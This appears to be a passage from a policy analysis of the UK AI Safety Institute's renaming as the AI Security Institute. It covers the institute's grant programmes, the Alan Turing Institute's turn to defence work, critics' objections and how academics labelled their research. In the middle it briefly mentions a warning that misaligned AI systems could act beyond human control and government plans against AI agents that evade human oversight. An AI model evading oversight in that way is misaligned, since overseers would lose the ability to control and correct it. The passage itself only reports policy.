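These differences may have less to do with the new name than with the order in which AISI launched its programmes. The wording of a second systemic call would have been a much better guide to the effect of the renaming. AISI does not appear to have published one, although £4.5 million of the scheme's £8.5 million was meant for later phases. When AISI described the scheme in 2025, its examples were financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, and no longer included education, the media or law.

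The calls also aimed to build different communities. One of the first goals of the 2024 grants was "to build a community of researchers" in systemic safety, including groups that AISI knew little about. AISI counted a shared understanding among the grant holders as one of its main measures of success. It intended the Challenge Fund to bridge the gap between itself and academia, and the Alignment Project to expand a global field.

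### Alignment as a source of trust

When the government announced the first Alignment Project awards in February 2026, it said that progress on alignment would raise public confidence in AI and help hospitals and public services adopt it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption".

Kyle had already used this argument for the systemic grants in October 2024, before the renaming, and ministers used it again for the Challenge Fund and at the Alignment Project's launch. It seems to be their standard reason for funding any research on AI risk, but the kind of work expected to earn the trust changed.

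Public trust is a better reason for the 2024 grants than for alignment research. A patient who distrusts a hospital's triage software probably wants to know whether it makes mistakes, who checks it and whether it treats people like her fairly. Alignment research could help with the first of these. But a system can do exactly what its developers and users intend and still be unfair, if they intend something unfair or haven't thought about fairness. Public trust is closer to what the Responsible AI researchers at Southampton, Glasgow or Northumbria study, and the government was using their reasons to justify funding alignment research.

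### Critics and defenders

The fullest criticism from a university outside Oxford and Cambridge came from Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at Nottingham. Rachovitsa's *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* praised Britain for the Bletchley summit and for creating the first AI safety institute, but argued that in 2025 Britain had turned away from safety to match American priorities. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February, and both renamed their institutes. They also proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members refused.

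She based part of her case on vocabulary. She found that AISI had removed "unequal outcomes", "harming individual welfare" and "public accountability" from its public pages, and had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", a term she called obscure. In her view, these changes also discard expertise, because nobody will assess a risk that no institute is supposed to study, and the risk will then remain "speculative".

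She is right that AISI dropped accountability and unequal treatment. Her point about resilience is weaker, because the word was in use before the renaming. The 2024 guide included a call for ways to "build resilience in societal systems", and studies of courts and of skills at work were among the projects under that heading.

Rachovitsa also defines AI security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, and says that AISI now works only on security risks. The Alignment Project doesn't fit that description, because it is about systems that cause harm without any attacker. AISI uses "security" for any serious danger to the public, including danger from the system itself.

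Others objected immediately, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, who said he was "deeply concerned". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a shift from safety to national security.

The main defence of the change is that AISI, and later ministers, kept working on what people at Oxford in 2010 would have called AI safety. AISI's largest grant programme is on alignment. When the programme began, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving warned that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability to control". By October 2026 ministers were treating the same danger as a matter of national resilience. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed stronger protection for hospitals and utilities against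 AI systems that evade human oversight, and plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents. That month's Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to deal with "rogue" agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

Both sides can be right, because they have different researchers in mind. The years after the renaming brought alignment researchers in places like Edinburgh and Bristol more public money and political attention than ever before, but AISI became a less likely funder for a lawyer in Nottingham or a sociologist in Leeds.

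Kyle told the second group that his department dealt with their subjects elsewhere. That became less reassuring when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the department in July 2026. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, AI regulation and research funding went to the business department, and online safety and misinformation went to the culture department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Narayan holds his post jointly across the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, and this may keep AISI and UKRI in touch. But one ministry now decides on AISI's work and another funds most university research.

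### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, which had worked on health, the environment and other subjects since 2015, changed direction more sharply than AISI. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, that its non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" (Computer Weekly, *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*). He also suggested new leadership (BBC, *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*). Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. On 15 August the institute agreed to "step up" its work on defence and national security (Times Higher Education, *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure*, 2025).

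The Alan Turing Institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio. The Stack reported that a significant number would close, finish or move elsewhere, so not all were cancelled. In September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she was leaving (Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025)), and Kyle lost his post in a reshuffle, but the new direction continued. In April 2026 a review by UKRI, the institute's main funder, praised its science but found weak strategy and poor value for money, and recommended that it concentrate on security and defence, according to Arab48's *فشل وضعف في الأداء* (2026), a report in Arabic. By November a midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money (Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026)).

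Kyle's letter was one of several causes. The institute had already begun to reorganise, and researchers and former staff had long complained that it achieved too little and had failed to prepare the government for major advances in AI. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) blamed the institute itself and described the protesting staff as people whose projects had been cut. Some of the 78 projects would probably have ended under any minister.

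Claridge (2025) reported in October, in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, that health and the environment were still among the Turing Institute's main subjects, alongside defence and national security. Its work on human rights looks more at risk. As Rachovitsa describes, Turing staff had helped the Council of Europe since 2020 to develop a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights and democracy, and that work is hard to present as defence research.

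The Alan Turing Institute's shift to security is good evidence of a funder's power over an institute that depends on it. It gives little reason to think academics changed their minds, since most of the staff who spoke to the press opposed it.

### Whether academics changed their work

The clearest new activity under the security label is a collaboration between universities. In February 2026 Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* described a two-year, £1.25 million project to help intelligence analysts decide which data to examine first. The Turing leads it, with Warwick, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Cardiff as partners. The project links these four universities in six pairs, while all of AISI's systemic grants together linked three pairs of universities outside Oxford and Cambridge.

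The project came from a "sandpit", a week in which EPSRC brought together 60 academics, government scientists and intelligence users to devise proposals. AISI had received its systemic proposals from existing teams. The difference suggests that researchers at these universities will work together when a funder introduces them and pays for the work.

The subject is defence rather than AI safety, but some of the research is similar to earlier work on autonomous systems. The team wants AI that can explain its advice and leaves the decision to the analyst, and it will study human factors and ethics. Southampton and Heriot-Watt worked on the same questions for cars and robots in the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Similar expertise is now being used for defence, whether or not the same people are involved.

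Oxford also leads research in the £8.22 million Laboratory for AI Security Research, with the Turing as a partner, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership*. The government set up the laboratory before it renamed AISI, so some academics were using the security label before Kyle's speech.

Universities outside Oxford and Cambridge have shown little sign of following AISI's change of name. York has instead moved towards "safe", and now recruits to its doctoral centre in "Safe AI Systems". The student groups at Edinburgh, Durham, Cardiff and Nottingham all still use "AI safety". No centre at these universities seems to have replaced "safety" with "security" in its title.

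Academic researchers had little financial reason to adopt the word "security", because their main funder, UKRI, did not adopt it. UKRI's first AI strategy, in February 2026, set aside £1.6 billion over four years, which is about six times AISI's budget each year. Ministers justified the spending by the prospect of better healthcare, clean energy and growth, and the strategy included support for the careers of "ethics specialists", according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*.

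Academics have also said little about the renaming. Rachovitsa wrote as an individual, and British AI safety researchers do not appear to have published a joint statement for or against it. Their silence when the government dropped the word "safety" may suggest that the community is not well organised. But many of those with the most to say also hoped for grants from AISI, and alignment researchers had little to object to.

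Even a large number of new titles would have been hard to interpret, because applicants describe their work to suit the funding call. Suppose a group at Bristol studies how small changes to an image can fool a vision system. It could describe this work as robustness to a machine learning conference, trustworthiness to UKRI and protection against hostile manipulation to AISI, without changing its experiments. All 20 teams with systemic grants had applied to the AI Safety Institute by 26 November 2024. Their projects stayed the same when they did the research for the renamed AI Security Institute.

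Comparing what researchers tell funders with what they publish could help show whether their work has changed or only how they describe it. UKRI publishes summaries of its grants, so an analyst could count how often the Bristol group used "security" in summaries and in papers before and after February 2025. If the word became more common in the summaries but not the papers, the group had probably only changed how it presented its work to funders. New co-authors from the security services, papers at security conferences and PhD students on defence topics would be signs that the research itself had changed. Papers from grants awarded in 2025 will keep appearing into 2027, so it is too early for a reliable count.

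Security work can also change how much academics publish, even when their subject stays the same. Kyle said in Munich that the results of AISI's tests on models from around the world could not be discussed publicly, though Britain would share them with its allies. An academic who joined that work might learn a great deal and publish none of it, so a co-authorship map would understate their tie to AISI.
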